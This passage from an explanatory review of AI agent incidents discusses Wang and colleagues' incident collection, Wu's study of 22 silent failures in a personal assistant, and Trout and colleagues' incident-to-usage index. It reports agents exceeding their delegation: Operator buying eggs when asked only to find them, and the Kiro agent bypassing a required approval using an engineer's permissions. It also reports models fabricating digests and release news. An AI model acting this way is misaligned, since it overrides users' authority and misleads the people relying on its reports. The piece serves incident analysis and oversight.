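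Broad categories make precedents easy to find, so these precedents support the continuity view less than they seem to. The category for exceeding what the user delegated includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. It also includes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that bought a dozen eggs when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. A spending limit could have prevented the purchase but not the change to the photograph.

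The largest contrast is in the time to intervene, which was a problem in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. This makes sense, since a wrong answer from a chatbot usually does harm only after somebody acts on it. But Wang and colleagues caution that the high-autonomy cases are mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products or changes in what journalists report.

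They conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how an organisation deploys an agent, and not only on the model. The egg purchase supports this, because the same model without access to a payment card would have returned a list of prices. However, the collection does not compare one model deployed in several ways, so the size of the effect is unknown. Wang and colleagues propose such a test for future work.

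A collection of incidents also repeats the errors of its sources. Wang and colleagues classify the Kiro outage as a case in which the agent inherited an engineer's permissions and bypassed the required approval, but they do not mention that Amazon disputes parts of that account. The repositories rarely record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could have undone them. Aircraft accident investigators can often get comparable details from a flight recorder.

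### 22 failures that raised no alarm

Public repositories depend on somebody noticing a failure and telling a journalist. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, examined failures that initially went unnoticed in a single personal assistant, which Wu designed and runs on one Mac. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs with the help of language models and sends the results by chat message. Wu included all 22 incidents between April 9 and June 2, 2026 that reached the live system, continued for a time while all automatic indicators looked normal, and later received a full postmortem.

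| Class | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped operating step, or a diagnostic tool that could not see the fault | 8 | 36% | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |
| Error that vanished or lost its cause on the way | 5 | 23% | An exhausted quota reached the user as "Bad Gateway" |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | 18% | A program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong |
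| Fabricated output | 4 | 18% | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1 | 5% | Code that worked on the development system failed on the Mac |

Wu divides nearly every incident into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer that hides it. In one case, a malformed character in text from the web triggered the incident by making a request fail. A logging function amplified it by writing error messages into the same channel as the data, so the messages filled a store meant for news. A language model then turned these messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine digest. Every test passed, and the fluent result concealed the error.

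The most important repair was to send error messages through a separate channel. Wu argues that fixing only the trigger would have left the underlying problem in place, because there will always be another malformed character. The Knight Capital failure also had a trigger and other faults. A reused flag started the old program, a missing counter let orders multiply, and staff did not read the warning emails.

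Wu considers fabrication specific to systems that generate language. But in one of the four fabrication cases, an ordinary script presented leftover headings as a finished review after the call to the model failed. A model invented the misleading text in the other three, which make up 14% of the 22 incidents. Models also contributed to other classes of incident. In one, the agent saved its notes in a file that the surrounding software treated as a control signal, and the user received no replies for 13 hours.

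Most of the other failures would be familiar to anyone who has maintained ordinary software. The one that went unnoticed longest, for 60 days, was a failing backup. The Mac's security rules blocked both the backup and the tools meant to diagnose it, and the system recorded the tools' empty output as normal. Operators at Three Mile Island had similarly trusted a light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

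The assistant had 4,286 automated tests, yet people noticed about 70% of these failures by reading its output. That share is partly a selection effect, because faults that tests caught early never became silent incidents. It still suggests that someone should regularly read an agent's output. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

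Wu also compared 15 of the incidents with the system's safety checks. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, but those added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Some checks had been useless without anyone knowing, including 67 that had run no code for months. Wu now tests each new check by breaking what it is supposed to protect. This is good practice for any automation, especially for an agent whose output may look right when it is wrong.

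These shares come from one unusual system with an attentive owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, an AI model that had also helped build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper. No independent reviewer checked the classification. The collection also necessarily excludes failures that nobody had detected.

### Incidents without a count of use

Neither collection gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble. If the systems behind the 242 high-autonomy incidents had carried out a million tasks, the rate would be about one reported incident per 4,000 tasks, but with a billion tasks it would be about one per 4 million. The reports would look the same in both cases. Both collections also select cases by outcome, which makes them a poor sample of failures.

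The number of incidents is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of one model count as one incident or many. A database might record the attack on Hugging Face as a single incident, although about 700 agents took part.

Trout and colleagues tried to estimate incidents relative to usage, much as road safety is measured in deaths per vehicle mile. They combined public incident reports, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures into an incident index, and they combined user numbers, computing volume and business spending into a usage index. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. They recalculated the ratio without one or two of the data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

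This is some evidence that harm is growing more slowly than use, but we can learn little about agents from it. Most of the usage figures come from consumer products, and the incident index includes account bans and content that companies removed before it did harm. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the result as directional. They also suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported, which alone could explain the fall. If one in ten incidents became public in 2023 and one in fifty did in 2025, the reported ratio would drop by 80% with no change in the true ratio.

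Developers could produce better figures, because their software already logs tasks and tool calls. For each type of job, a company could publish how many tasks its agents completed, how often they attempted a forbidden action, and how often people had to reverse something an agent did. An outside auditor would need to check the definitions, since a company could make its record look better by changing what counts as an attempt.

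Even accurate incident rates would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so insurers' models will lag behind the agents they cover. Anyone who uses last year's incidents to predict next year's therefore has to decide how much the old record should count, which is a smaller version of the judgement needed to apply lessons from past automation.
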